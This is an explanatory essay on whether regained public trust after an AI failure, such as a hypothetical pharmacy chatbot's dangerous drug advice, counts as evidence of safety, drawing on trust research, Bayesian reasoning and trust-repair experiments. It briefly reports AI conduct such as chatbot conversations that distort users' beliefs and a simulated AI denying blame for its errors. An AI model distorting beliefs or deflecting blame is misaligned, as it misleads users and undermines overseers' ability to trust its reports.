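# Should Trust in an AI System After a Failure Count as Evidence of Its Safety?

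## What do trust, trustworthiness and a safety signal mean?

When an artificial intelligence (AI) system harms someone in public, people usually trust it less for a while. Trust may return after the company that makes the system apologizes, explains what happened, changes the software or does some mix of these. Researchers call such efforts trust repair. They have studied trust in machines for decades, first in aircraft, ships and factories and now in chatbots and driverless cars. Regulators, insurers and customers, however, want to know whether the system will hurt anyone again. They may be tempted to treat trust as a measure of safety, because it is easier to ask people whether they trust a system than to measure how safe it is.

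Suppose a pharmacy chain runs a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. It wrongly tells a customer that he can take two drugs together, and he ends up in hospital. The chief executive apologises on television and announces an update. Before the incident, 62% of customers told pollsters that they trusted the chatbot. A week afterwards 35% did, and three months later the figure is 60%. An assessor, such as a regulator or an insurer, can't tell from this recovery whether the next customer is at less risk. The update may work and customers may have noticed, or it may do nothing and trust may have returned because the apology went down well or the story dropped out of the news.

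### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Most work on trust in machines goes back to a model of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, defined trust as a person's willingness to be vulnerable to another party because they expect that party to do something that matters to them, whether or not they can monitor or control it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, applied the idea to machines and defined trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. They called trust an attitude to separate it from intention and behaviour. In the framework they borrowed from social psychology, beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour only when circumstances allow. For example,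 an operator can trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on.

Reliance means using a system or acting on its output, and it can happen without trust. Mayer and colleagues give the example of an employee who cooperates with a distrusted colleague because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. In their model, a person takes a risk when their trust exceeds the risk they perceive in the situation, so reliance can rise when perceived risk falls, even if trust stays the same. A pharmacy customer who returns to the chatbot only to ask about hay fever tablets may see less risk in that question without trusting the chatbot any more than before.

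Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system or its maker that would justify trust, whether or not anyone perceives them. Mayer and colleagues identified three. Ability is skill within a specific domain. Benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit in it. Integrity is holding to principles that person finds acceptable, which includes matching actions to words. In their model, trust depends on perceived trustworthiness, which is how the trusting person sees these properties, and that perception can be wrong.

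For the pharmacy's assessor, ability matters most directly, because another dangerous answer would most likely come from a chatbot that still can't handle drug interactions. A televised apology is mainly about benevolence and integrity, so trust could recover without any improvement in ability. Benevolence and integrity also affect safety, though less directly: a company that cares about its customers is more likely to look for the next fault.

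They also fit a company better than software, as *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (Haritz, Krone and Liebig, 2026) points out. Lee and See instead describe a machine by its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone built it). Ordinary people don't separate machine and maker so neatly. *Public trust in generative artificial intelligence in China* (Lai, Ran and colleagues, 2026) analyses interviews with 68 students and teachers, one of whom distrusted generative AI in general because developers had trained it on artists' work without permission. That is a judgement about developers, but a survey would have recorded it as distrust of the technology.

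Trust also depends on the user. In *Trust, distrust, and appropriate reliance in (X)AI*, Visser, Peters and colleagues (2023) cite a meta-analysis in which users' expertise and personality predicted their trust in AI. They conclude that trustworthiness influences trust but does not fully determine it.

### Calibrated trust and warranted trust

Trust is calibrated when it matches the system's trustworthiness. Overtrust is more trust than the system deserves, and undertrust is less (Lee and See call undertrust "distrust", a word other researchers use for active suspicion). Lee and See illustrate overtrust with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*. Its automated navigation failed, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Their example of undertrust is paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. Low trust after an incident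 may therefore be an error or exactly right, and nobody can tell which without measuring the system separately.

Two other terms from Lee and See are useful after an incident. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large improvement in the system produces only a small change in trust. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or time. A customer could sensibly trust the pharmacy's chatbot on opening hours but not on drug interactions, and a poll figure of 60% combines the two. For an assessor who wants to know whether an update worked, resolution and specificity arguably matter more than calibration, because trust that is always too high still carries information about change if it rises and falls with the system's capability.

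Calibration compares the level of trust with the level of trustworthiness but doesn't explain why they match. In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) define warranted trust by its cause. They use "contract" to mean a specific behaviour that a person expects of a system, such as giving correct answers or not discriminating by race. A system is trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. Trust is warranted only if that trustworthiness causes it, so that changing the system's capability would change the trust.

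Their example is a user who trusts a model's predictions because the model has an attractive interface. Good interfaces and good models tend to go together, since a large budget pays for both. But if someone made the predictions worse and left the interface alone, this user's trust wouldn't change, so it is unwarranted. A good system can attract unwarranted trust too. Suppose the pharmacy's update did remove the fault, but customers came back only because they liked the apology. Their trust now matches the chatbot's quality, but it would have recovered even if the update had failed. Jacovi and colleagues mention "calibrated" as another name for warranted trust, but in a case like this trust matches the system's quality without being caused by it, and an assessor should care about the cause.

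Customers can have warranted trust in software they don't understand. Jacovi and colleagues allow such trust to rest on a track record, test results or an expert's opinion, provided that only a capable system could pass the evaluation. Customers who came back because independent pharmacists had tested the update thoroughly would have good grounds for trusting it.

The definition of warranted trust is loose. It requires only that changing the system could in theory change the trust, and almost any trust would give way if the system got bad enough. A more useful measure is how much trust is warranted. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, handicapping or improving the model, then measuring trust again and taking the size of the shift as the amount of warranted trust. Researchers can do this in a laboratory, but after a real incident the apology, the update and the news coverage all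 arrive within a few weeks, and nobody can vary one while holding the other two constant.

### How researchers measure trust

Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Jian, Bisantz and Drury wrote the most popular one in 2000 for automation in general. People rate twelve statements from 1 to 7, including "The system is deceptive" and "I am confident in the system". Two recent studies checked whether the questionnaire works for AI.

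McGrath, Lack and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, gave 270 people a short written story about a self-driving car, a shopping assistant or a medical diagnosis app that had performed either well or badly. Trust scores were much higher when the system had performed well. For the medical app, they were 4.66 after good performance and 2.66 after bad. Trust scores also predicted whether people said they would use the system. For the car, adding them to a statistical model that already included the system's performance raised the share of variation in intended use that it explained from 35% to 77%. These were intentions about imaginary products, though, and nobody actually used one.

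*To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) showed 1,485 people videos of a chatbot and an automated vehicle, with each system working properly in one video and failing in another. On a trust questionnaire, the chatbot's average score was 4.57 when it answered correctly and 2.00 when it made mistakes such as calling 50 bigger than 5,000. So the questionnaire can detect bad performance, at least when the failure is blatant and everyone has just watched it. Most real incidents are a much harder test, because the public sees one failure and then hears about a fix.

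McGrath and colleagues averaged all twelve answers into one score, but Scharowski and colleagues found that a single scale running from distrust to trust fitted their data badly. Separate trust and distrust scores fitted better, though this version still missed two of the four criteria they had set, one of which they expected it to miss because the sample was so large. The two scores correlated at −0.70, whereas the questionnaire's creators had reported about −0.95. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge that some of the split may come from the wording, since all the distrust items are phrased negatively and people answer negative items differently. Even so, a middling single score could come from someone who has never formed a view of the pharmacy's chatbot, or from someone who likes it and now double-checks everything it says about drugs.

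Questionnaires do not measure ability, benevolence and integrity as three separate things when the trustee is an AI system. *The persuasive power of large language models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.966 between benevolence and integrity, and dropped the three-part model. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (2025) also found a single factor for the two. Lai and colleagues surveyed 934 people in China and found that the integrity items mostly grouped with competence instead. An assessor probably could not use a survey to learn whether an apology had restored belief in a chatbot's honesty, as opposed to its goodwill or its skill.

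Three of the ten items that Lai and colleagues kept have the form "I would trust generative AI tools more if they could explain their outputs". Someone who hardly trusts these tools can strongly agree, which raises their overall trust score.

Researchers can observe whether people follow a system's advice instead of asking them whether they trust it. This measures reliance, which is not consistently related to trust. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026), self-reported trust and agreement with the AI correlated at 0.425 across all participants, so trust accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. But the reported correlations were negative within the separate groups, each of which saw a different kind of explanation or none. This change of sign is hard to interpret, and it would be rash to infer trust from agreement on this evidence. *Right Advice, Wrong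 Reasons* (2026), citing earlier work, notes that people also accept advice despite reservations about the system.

Agreement with an AI system also doesn't show that a person relied on it, because they may have thought the same already. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI when it is right and ignore it when it is wrong. Most had participants decide in more than one step, so that researchers could see whether the advice changed anyone's mind, and all compared the advice with a known right answer. A company's ordinary usage records seldom contain the person's view before the advice or a known right answer.

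Companies have more data on continued use than on any other measure, but it is weak evidence of trust. As Lai and colleagues point out, people keep using a tool because it is convenient, their employer requires it, switching is a nuisance, or they have no alternative. According to *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, chat records show what users typed next but little of their private beliefs or later decisions. If the pharmacy chain closed its telephone line in the same month as the incident, use of the chatbot might well go up even if customers trusted it less.

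Opinion polls reach people whom the other measures miss, including those who stopped using the system, but they typically use one broad question. Mayer and colleagues objected long ago that "Do you trust them?" needs completing with "trust them to do what?" Jacovi and colleagues argue that trust exists only where a person has something to lose, and many people who answer a poll about driverless cars have never been near one. Their answers are perhaps better described as a record of the cars' reputation. Counting social media posts is an even less direct measure of trust, since what people discuss most may not be what affects their own trust.

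Even a perfect measure of trust would measure people, not the AI system. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of trust measures, warns that a high or low trust score alone cannot show that a person has good judgement. One also has to know whether the person's trust changes with evidence about how the system performs.

### Trust as evidence and trust as a target

A safety signal is an observation that should change an assessor's estimate of how likely a system is to cause harm. Someone who proposes counting trust as a safety signal may mean one of two things. The assessor may use trust alongside other evidence to revise the estimate up or down. Or others may set a trust target and judge the developer by it. For example, a regulator might let the pharmacy relaunch its chatbot once trust is back at 60%, or the board might tie a bonus to the figure.

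To serve as evidence of safety, trust only has to be dependably associated with it. In the interface example, an assessor who saw high trust could infer something about the model, even though the trust was unwarranted, as long as developers who paid for good interfaces also paid for good models. If trust becomes the target, that inference weakens, because developers then have a reason to pay for the interface alone. A target needs to be closer to warranted trust, so that developers raise it by improving the system.

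Impression management threatens both. It is action intended to change how others see a person or an organisation, whether or not the underlying facts change. It can be honest, as when a company publishes true test results to win customers back. But a company whose system has not improved can do much of the same and regain trust that way. Jacovi and colleagues cite a study in which an interface could raise doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites another in which citations increased trust in a chatbot's answers even when the sources only weakly supported them.

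When an assessor uses trust as evidence of safety, impression management can raise trust without changing the system. A company has most reason to use it straight after an incident, when the assessor is watching the trust figure most closely. An assessor who knows what the company did can try to discount for it. If trust is instead the target, the company is rewarded for the impression management itself, and a television apology costs the pharmacy chain much less than rebuilding the part of the chatbot that handles drug interactions.

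## When is a change in trust evidence of a change in safety?

Trust in the pharmacy's chatbot fell from 62% to 35% and came back to 60%. How far that should reassure an assessor depends on how often trust would have come back with the fault still in place. Probability theory has an exact rule for this. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 50% means odds of 1 and a probability of 80% means odds of 4. After a new observation,

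posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the assessor's odds that the update removed the fault, before taking the rebound in trust into account. The posterior odds are the odds after taking it into account. The likelihood ratio is the probability that trust would rebound if the update removed the fault, divided by the probability that it would rebound if the fault remained.

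The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the assessor thinks a fix is as likely to work as not, so the prior odds are 1. Among ordinary customers, trust rebounds after 70% of fixes that work and 60% of fixes that don't. The likelihood ratio is 70/60, or about 1.17, so a rebound raises the probability that the fix works from 50% to about 54%. Among pharmacists who have studied the update, trust rebounds after 80% of fixes that work and 20% of fixes that don't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a rebound in their trust raises the probability from 50% to 80%.

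| Whose trust (invented figures) | Rebound if fixed | Rebound if not fixed | Likelihood ratio | Probability of a real fix after a rebound | Probability of a real fix after no rebound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary customers | 70% | 60% | 1.17 | 54% | 43% |
| Informed pharmacists | 80% | 20% | 4 | 80% | 20% |
| A group that nearly always forgives | 95% | 95% | 1 | 50% | 50% |

The forgiving group shows why the "rebound if fixed" column is not enough on its own. This group's trust nearly always returns after a real fix, but it returns just as often without one, so its return is not evidence of safety. Kaur (2026) makes the same point in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* about red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into harmful output. If an attack succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones, a failed attack multiplies the odds that the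 model is safe by nine. If it succeeds against 90% of both, a failed attack is not evidence of safety.

The assessor's conclusion also depends on the prior. An assessor who initially thinks there is a 20% chance the fix worked would raise that estimate to about 23% if trust rebounded among ordinary customers, and to 50% if it rebounded among the pharmacists.

Polling more customers would measure their trust more precisely but add little evidence about the fault. Nine independent rebounds, each with a ratio of 1.17, would together be about as strong evidence as one with a ratio of 4. But the pharmacy's customers all watched the same apology and read the same headlines, so their opinions are not independent. Kaur cites the data processing inequality, a result from information theory, to argue that relabelling or aggregating a result can't add evidence that the result did not contain. If customers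 know about the update only from the company's announcement, the assessor can't learn more about the fault by polling a million of them than by reading the announcement.

### Why users rarely see rare failures

Besides the announcement, customers' only evidence is their own use of the chatbot, which is poor evidence about rare failures.

Suppose a fix cuts a chatbot's rate of dangerous answers from 1 in 1,000 uses to 1 in 10,000. The chance that someone sees no dangerous answers in 100 uses rises from about 90% (0.999^100) to about 99% (0.9999^100). The chatbot is ten times safer, but most users would have seen no dangerous answers even without the fix. The likelihood ratio for 100 uses without a dangerous answer is 99/90, or about 1.1, which would raise an assessor's confidence that the fix worked from 50% to about 52%.

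A failure rate of around 1 in 1,000 is plausible. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude, and found a severe potential to distort the user's beliefs about reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000. Users may not recognise a failure when it happens. The pharmacy's customer presumably thought the answer about his medicines was fine until he got to hospital. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average, as did those where users appeared to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average where users had acted on the chatbot's advice, and often regretted it.

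The difference is easier to see across many customers, at least in principle. Of 1,000 people with 100 uses each, about 95 would get at least one dangerous answer before the fix and about 10 after it. If all of them recognised the danger and stopped trusting the chatbot, and nobody else changed their mind, trust would be between eight and nine percentage points higher with the fix than without it. A good poll could detect that, but the pharmacy's figure fell by 27 points and rose by 25 within three months, and an eight-point shift would be hard to distinguish from swings that size. If failures were a hundred times rarer, the same fix would raise trust by less than a tenth of a point.

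A new failure is more informative than a clean record. Under the same two failure rates, exactly one dangerous answer in 100 uses is about nine times more probable if the fix didn't work, and would cut the assessor's confidence in the fix from 50% to about 10%. Kaur finds a similar asymmetry in safety tests, where one observed failure is stronger evidence than a clean result if harm is rare enough, but weaker if harm is common. A second fall in trust after the update might therefore deserve more attention than the recovery, if customers are reacting to new failures and not just hearing about the old one again.

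The "rule of three" gives a quick estimate of how much use it takes to learn something from a clean record. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no deaths or complications in a series of operations. If an event has not happened in n cases, and n is more than 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is 3/n. If the true risk were 3/n, there would be only about a 5% chance of seeing n cases without the event. After 100 clean uses, someone can therefore rule out, with 95% confidence, a failure rate above about 3%, which is thirty times the chatbot's rate before the fix. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean uses.

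Drug regulators face the same problem with side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, their guidance recommends using the rule of three to assign these effects a frequency, and advises against relying on how often people happen to report them.

For driving the numbers are far larger. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, worked at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and asked how many miles driverless cars would have to cover to demonstrate their safety. If R is the probability of getting through one mile without a failure, the number of failure-free miles needed for confidence C is

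n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

That calculation assumes that nobody dies, which makes the test easier. Suppose instead that the cars' true death rate is 20% below the human rate. They would need to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of demonstrating that improvement with 95% confidence, which would take the same fleet roughly 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars at least match the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles.

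Not everyone accepts totals this large. In *Automated Driving System Safety*, Young (2020) put the mileage needed to assess fatal-crash safety in the millions for California, the United States and China, but at 1.9 billion for Sweden, where fatal crashes are already rare. Even the lower figures are far more miles than any one passenger will ever ride.

Kalra and Paddock add that developers will probably change the cars during testing, so even more miles may be needed. This caveat matters most after an incident, because the fix is itself a change, and the miles driven before it are evidence about the old software.

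By the end of June 2026, Waymo's driverless taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. That is still too few for a statistically significant result on deaths, but it is enough for one on injuries. Waymo had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. A passenger could hardly notice even that large a difference, because the chance of travelling 1,000 miles without an injury crash is about 99.6% at the human rate and 99.9% at Waymo's.

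Failures also cluster, which makes the average user's experience even less relevant. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models fail in systematic patterns, and proposed testing mainly where failures are likely because testing everywhere equally would be impractical. A pharmacy customer who has asked an AI system 100 questions about opening hours has learned little about how reliably it answers questions about drug interactions. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) warns that a model can also look safe in a developer's small beta test and then produce dangerous answers once it handles billions of requests.

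### Other reasons for trust to return

If so few customers can see whether the fix worked, something else probably explains much of the change in trust. Even if the pharmacy's update did nothing, trust could still return, perhaps in roughly this order.

The chief executive's apology may persuade customers that the company cares, and the announcement of the update may persuade them that the danger is over. Customers can believe both even if the update doesn't work. Researchers have run experiments to test how much words alone can raise trust.

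A customer polled in the first week after the incident has probably just seen the story and may answer with the man in hospital in mind. Three months later, no new reports remind customers of him, and some of the people polled may never have heard of the incident.

Forgetting is a separate process, since it affects people who followed the story closely. They may remember that a chatbot failed but not which company's chatbot it was or how serious the failure was. Meanwhile, they have used the chatbot a few more times without trouble. Those uses are very weak evidence of its safety, but they are recent and first-hand.

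If the company surveys only its current users, measured trust can also recover because distrustful customers have left, without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 350 of 1,000 customers trust the chatbot after the incident and 650 don't. If 420 of the 650 stop using it, 350 of the remaining 580 trust it, or 60%, which is enough to produce the pharmacy's entire rebound. Sharma and colleagues had a related problem when they studied rated conversations over a year. Conversations with a potential for harm became more common, but the researchers could not tell how much of the increase came from a change in who was giving feedback.

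Finally, some customers keep using the chatbot without trusting it because they have no alternative. Their stated trust may also recover in time, either because they use it repeatedly without incident or because they are uncomfortable depending every week on something they consider dangerous. This last step is a plausible guess about psychology.

A real fix may still have a substantial effect on trust, and the invented figures for ordinary customers are consistent with one. Suppose these other causes restore trust in 60% of all cases, and a real fix restores it in a quarter of the remaining cases. Trust then rebounds in 60% of unfixed cases and 60% + (0.25 × 40%) = 70% of fixed ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.17. If the other causes restored trust in only 10% of cases, the same fix would give rebounds of 10% and 32.5%. The ratio would be 3.25, and a rebound would raise the assessor's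 probability of a real fix from 50% to 76%. So some of the customers' trust can be warranted, in the sense that the fix caused it, even if the rebound is nearly useless as evidence because it would probably have happened anyway.

An assessor should therefore judge a rebound in trust by considering what else happened. We would expect trust to recover after a month of advertising whether or not the company had fixed the system. A recovery would be harder to explain without a fix if it occurred among the same people while the failure was still in the news and the company had said nothing.

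### Responses that an unsafe developer can copy

A company's response might still be informative if companies with working fixes respond differently from companies without them. In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when this happens, using the example of employers who can see an applicant's education but not how productive the applicant will be. He calls education a signal, meaning an observable characteristic that people can change by spending money or effort. A signal can separate good applicants from bad ones only if the good ones need less money or effort to acquire it.

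In his simplified example, one group of workers produces 1 unit of value each and the other produces 2. Education of amount y costs a less productive worker y and a more productive worker y/2, counting money, time and effort. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a certain level of education and 1 to everyone else. If that level is 1.5, a less productive worker who gets the education ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and would do better to take the wage of 1. A more productive worker ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, and so gets the education. Employers who assume that educated applicants are more productive are therefore right, even though education adds nothing to productivity in the model. Any level between 1 and 2 separates the groups in this way. But if education cost both groups y/2, both would get it at a level of 1.5, and employers could learn nothing from it about a worker's productivity.

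A televised apology is like a degree that is equally hard for everyone to earn, because the pharmacy chain pays the same for airtime whether or not its update works. Announcing "improved safeguards" also costs the same either way. If companies make these statements whether or not their updates work, the statements have a likelihood ratio close to 1, and so does any trust based on them alone.

A company could instead promise to pay customers $1,000 for every dangerous answer (the numbers are again invented). If the chatbot answers a million questions a year, the promise costs $100,000 at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 and $1 million at 1 in 1,000. If winning back customers is worth $500,000, only the company with the working fix gains by making the promise. This assumes that customers recognise dangerous answers and claim the money, which, as with the thumbs-up ratings, they may not.

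Opening records to outsiders can work similarly. Waymo publishes its mileage and a list of its crashes, and other researchers can match the list against the reports Waymo must file with the federal regulator. A company with a bad record would have more to lose by opening its records.

Spence deliberately studied people who enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling. But a large AI developer will deal with the same customers and regulators for years, so a false announcement may hurt it considerably if someone later exposes it. This gives its announcements some value as evidence, even though they are easy to make. I would not put much weight on this for rare failures, because it could take a very long time for anyone to find out that the fix had failed.

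The other complication is that a signal can only reveal what the developer knows. A pharmacy chain that wrongly believes its update worked will offer the $1,000 as readily as one whose update did work. Independent testing does not have this limitation.

### Conditions for informative trust

Trust can rebound four times as often after a real fix as after a useless one only if people are responding to something that differs between the two cases. They need evidence about the fix itself, such as test results on the type of question that went wrong, or the number of failures and uses since the update. Ideally, the assessor doesn't already have this evidence, because an assessor who has read the pharmacists' test results and then also counts their trust as evidence has counted the same results twice.

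People must also be able to judge what they see. "No serious incidents since the update" sounds reassuring to almost anyone. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives two questions to ask when a medical trial reports no harm: how thorough were the methods for detecting it, and how many patients did the researchers study, and for how long? Both questions apply to the chatbot, and someone who doesn't think to ask them will probably trust a company that barely looked for failures as much as one that looked hard.

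Experts' independence from the developer matters because the developer can choose what to show. Experts who see only the results the company selected are in much the same position as customers who saw only the apology, and experts who hope for the company's business have a reason to judge it generously. People with their own information need the company's signals less. In *Signaling to Experts*, Kurlat and Scheuer (2017) extend Spence's signaling model to employers who have some direct but imperfect information about applicants, with some employers better informed than others.

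The evidence must also cover enough exposure, and a lack of reported failures is a poor indication of how much exposure there was. *Missing data as data* uses the example of burglaries: no reports from 99% of a city's people is much better evidence that there were none than no reports from 10%. People can build up enough exposure together if they pool their findings. If 300 pharmacists each put 100 varied drug-interaction questions to the updated chatbot, checked every answer and found no dangerous ones, together they would have the 30,000 clean uses needed to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000 on questions like those. Without pooling their results, each of them could rule out only a rate above 3%.

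## Can an apology or an announced fix raise trust by itself?

An apology or an announced fix might restore trust even without a working fix. Researchers can measure this effect by choosing at random who receives the message. A randomly assigned apology contains no information about how good the system is, so if the people who receive it trust the system more than those who don't, the apology itself caused the difference.

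### Apologies and denials between people

The experiments on machines grew out of earlier ones on people. In *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004), Kim, Ferrin and colleagues asked 200 students to imagine hiring a senior tax accountant. The students watched a filmed interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that her last employer had accused her of filing a tax return that understated a client's income. The alleged reason was either that she hadn't known the tax rules well enough, a failure of competence, or that she had done it on purpose, a failure of integrity. The applicant then either accepted responsibility and apologised, or denied the accusation and blamed office politics. In both cases she assured the recruiter that it wouldn't happen at the new firm. The recruiter had no proof of her guilt or innocence.

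In a second experiment, 444 students watched the interview and then read that the state accountancy board had audited the applicant's files and either found her guilty or cleared her. The table gives the average rating of her integrity, on a scale from 1 to 7, in both experiments.

| Accusation | What students learned about her guilt | After an apology | After a denial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Nothing | 5.32 | 4.27 |
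| Did it on purpose | Nothing | 2.73 | 4.39 |
| Didn't know the rules | Guilty | 4.60 | 2.62 |
| Did it on purpose | Guilty | 2.63 | 2.72 |
| Didn't know the rules | Innocent | 5.34 | 5.07 |
| Did it on purpose | Innocent | 3.39 | 5.30 |

When nobody knew the truth, an apology restored more trust than a denial after an accusation of incompetence, and a denial restored more after an accusation of dishonesty. In a pilot study with other students, the accusation of deliberate misreporting cut the integrity rating from 5.11 to 2.14, so a denial with no evidence behind it recovered roughly three-quarters of the loss. But in the first experiment, the response made almost no difference to ratings of the accused woman's competence (4.56 after an apology and 4.46 after a denial when the accusation was incompetence). So one response can produce a higher general trust score than another without improving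 people's view of ability any more.

Kim and colleagues explain the pattern by how people interpret single events. Only a skilled person can do something difficult, so one success is strong evidence of skill, while one failure is weak evidence against it because skilled people sometimes fail. Honesty is judged the opposite way. Dishonest people behave honestly much of the time, but people assume that an honest person never cheats, so they treat one act of cheating as proof of dishonesty. Admitting incompetence therefore does little harm and makes a promise to improve believable, while admitting dishonesty does damage that no promise can undo.

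This leniency about competence may be misplaced when applied to software. An accountant who slips once may have been tired, but language models' failures cluster, so one dangerous answer about drug interactions is a reason to expect more such answers.

What an applicant had said still affected trust after the board's ruling. Students gave a guilty applicant who had falsely denied deliberate misreporting almost the same integrity rating as one who had confessed to it, and Kim and colleagues conclude that students barely punished the lie on most measures. But willingness to hire her, the measure that mattered most to the applicant, was lower after a false denial (2.82) than after a confession (4.07). An innocent applicant who had apologised for deliberate misreporting was rated almost two points lower on integrity than an innocent applicant who had denied it, even though the board had cleared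 both. So an independent investigation may not be enough to make trust match the facts.

Saying nothing has the drawbacks of both an apology and a denial. Ferrin, Kim and colleagues (2007) argued in *Silence Speaks Volumes* that after an accusation of dishonesty, silence, like an apology, fails to address guilt, and that after an accusation of incompetence, silence, like a denial, fails to convey any intention to improve. Two laboratory studies with participants from two countries supported their argument.

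These experiments concern individuals. Fuoli et al. point out that specialists in crisis communication have generally recommended that companies apologize, which fits badly with the finding that denial can do better after an accusation of dishonesty. The pharmacy's incident could be reported as a failure of competence or of honesty, though the software fault would be the same, just as the tax return was the same in both versions of the interview. If the press reports that nobody thought to test the chatbot on drug interactions, a televised apology should be well received. If it reports that managers knew of the problem and launched anyway, the same apology may make things worse.

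### One AI system, five different responses

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, compared messages an AI system gave to repair trust. Half of the 300 participants, recruited online, identified shapes with the AI's help, and the other half identified animals. Some items were familiar, such as a circle or a dog, so participants could tell whether the AI was right. Others were obscure animals, such as the markhor, or shapes invented for the study, such as the "pyrangle". For these, participants had to decide whether to believe the AI, and they were not told afterwards whether it was right. The AI was simulated, which let the researchers choose when it made mistakes.

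Everyone went through three rounds of ten items. The AI's accuracy was 80% in the first round, 20% in the second and 80% again in the third. (The paper also describes a single mistake in each of the first and third rounds, which would make 90%, but the accuracy was the same for everyone.) Between the second and third rounds, participants saw one of four messages or no message, with 30 people in each of these five conditions for each task. The apology expressed regret, the denial rejected blame, and the promise committed the AI to doing better. The fourth message announced that the model behind the AI's answers had been updated. There was no actual model, but a six-second pause followed the message to make the update seem real.

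After each round, participants filled in a trust questionnaire scored from 1 to 7. Average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 for shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 for animals when accuracy collapsed. In the third round the AI was as accurate as in the first, but trust recovered only partly among people who saw no message. People who read about the update trusted the AI more than they had in the first round.

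The table shows how much each message changed third-round trust compared with no message, after adjusting for each person's earlier trust and general attitude to automation. The figures for the apology, promise and denial are differences between other comparisons in the paper.

| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Announced update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
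| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The update message, which consisted of a few sentences and a pause, raised trust by about 0.7 points. That is almost exactly how much trust had fallen when the AI's accuracy dropped by 60 percentage points, from usually right to usually wrong. Part of the reason may be that trust doesn't track differences in accuracy closely in this setting, since such a large drop should arguably have lowered trust by more than three-quarters of a point.

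The evidence for the apology is weaker than the paper's discussion suggests. Pareek and colleagues call the apology substantially effective, but the only significant difference they report in its favour is over denial. It scored about 0.3 points higher than silence, and a study with 30 people per condition could easily miss a real difference of that size or show one by chance. The promise did no better than silence, even though all four messages opened by acknowledging that participants had lost trust and closed by hoping they would trust the AI again. It is therefore unlikely that the update message worked simply because the AI had responded.

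Participants' comments help explain the ranking. Several assumed that an updated model would be more accurate, and one had stopped suspecting the AI of giving wrong answers on purpose. Some found the promise insincere because it came from a machine. Some who saw the denial called the AI deceptive after watching it misidentify common shapes and animals. Pareek and colleagues suggest that the update message also gave people a cause for the errors, such as a faulty algorithm or bad training data, and so a reason to think the errors were over.

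The AI's accuracy was the same in every condition, so the experiment shows that messages can change trust without any difference in performance. It can't show that a message restores trust in a system that is still failing, because everyone who received a message also saw the AI improve. The pharmacy's fix might work or might not, and Pareek and colleagues tested only the case where it works. Their participants' comments suggest that the improvement mattered. One person forgave the AI after its apology but lost trust again when it misidentified a cow. Another liked the sound of the update but added that the AI also seemed to be doing better. Repeated failures limit how much trust messages can repair.

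However, these participants could spot a failed fix unusually easily, because they could check half of the AI's answers themselves and it takes only a few answers to tell 80% accuracy from 20%. The pharmacy's customers would rarely see a dangerous answer whether or not the update worked, so an announcement might affect their trust for longer than it did in this experiment. This is an inference, since the experiment didn't involve rare failures.

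### Announcing a fix when nothing has improved

Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, came nearer to testing a fix that doesn't work. They analysed data from 16 people who played a hospital worker in an online game of 60 rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to let a robot deliver medicine by itself or to steer it by remote control. Left to itself, the robot succeeded 75% of the time from beginning to end. After a failure, it displayed one of four messages:

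- a short explanation, such as having mixed up the room numbers
- a long explanation that announced a remedy, such as a staff member having cleaned its camera so that the mistake wouldn't happen again
- an apology with a promise
- a denial that blamed something else, such as wrong information about the room

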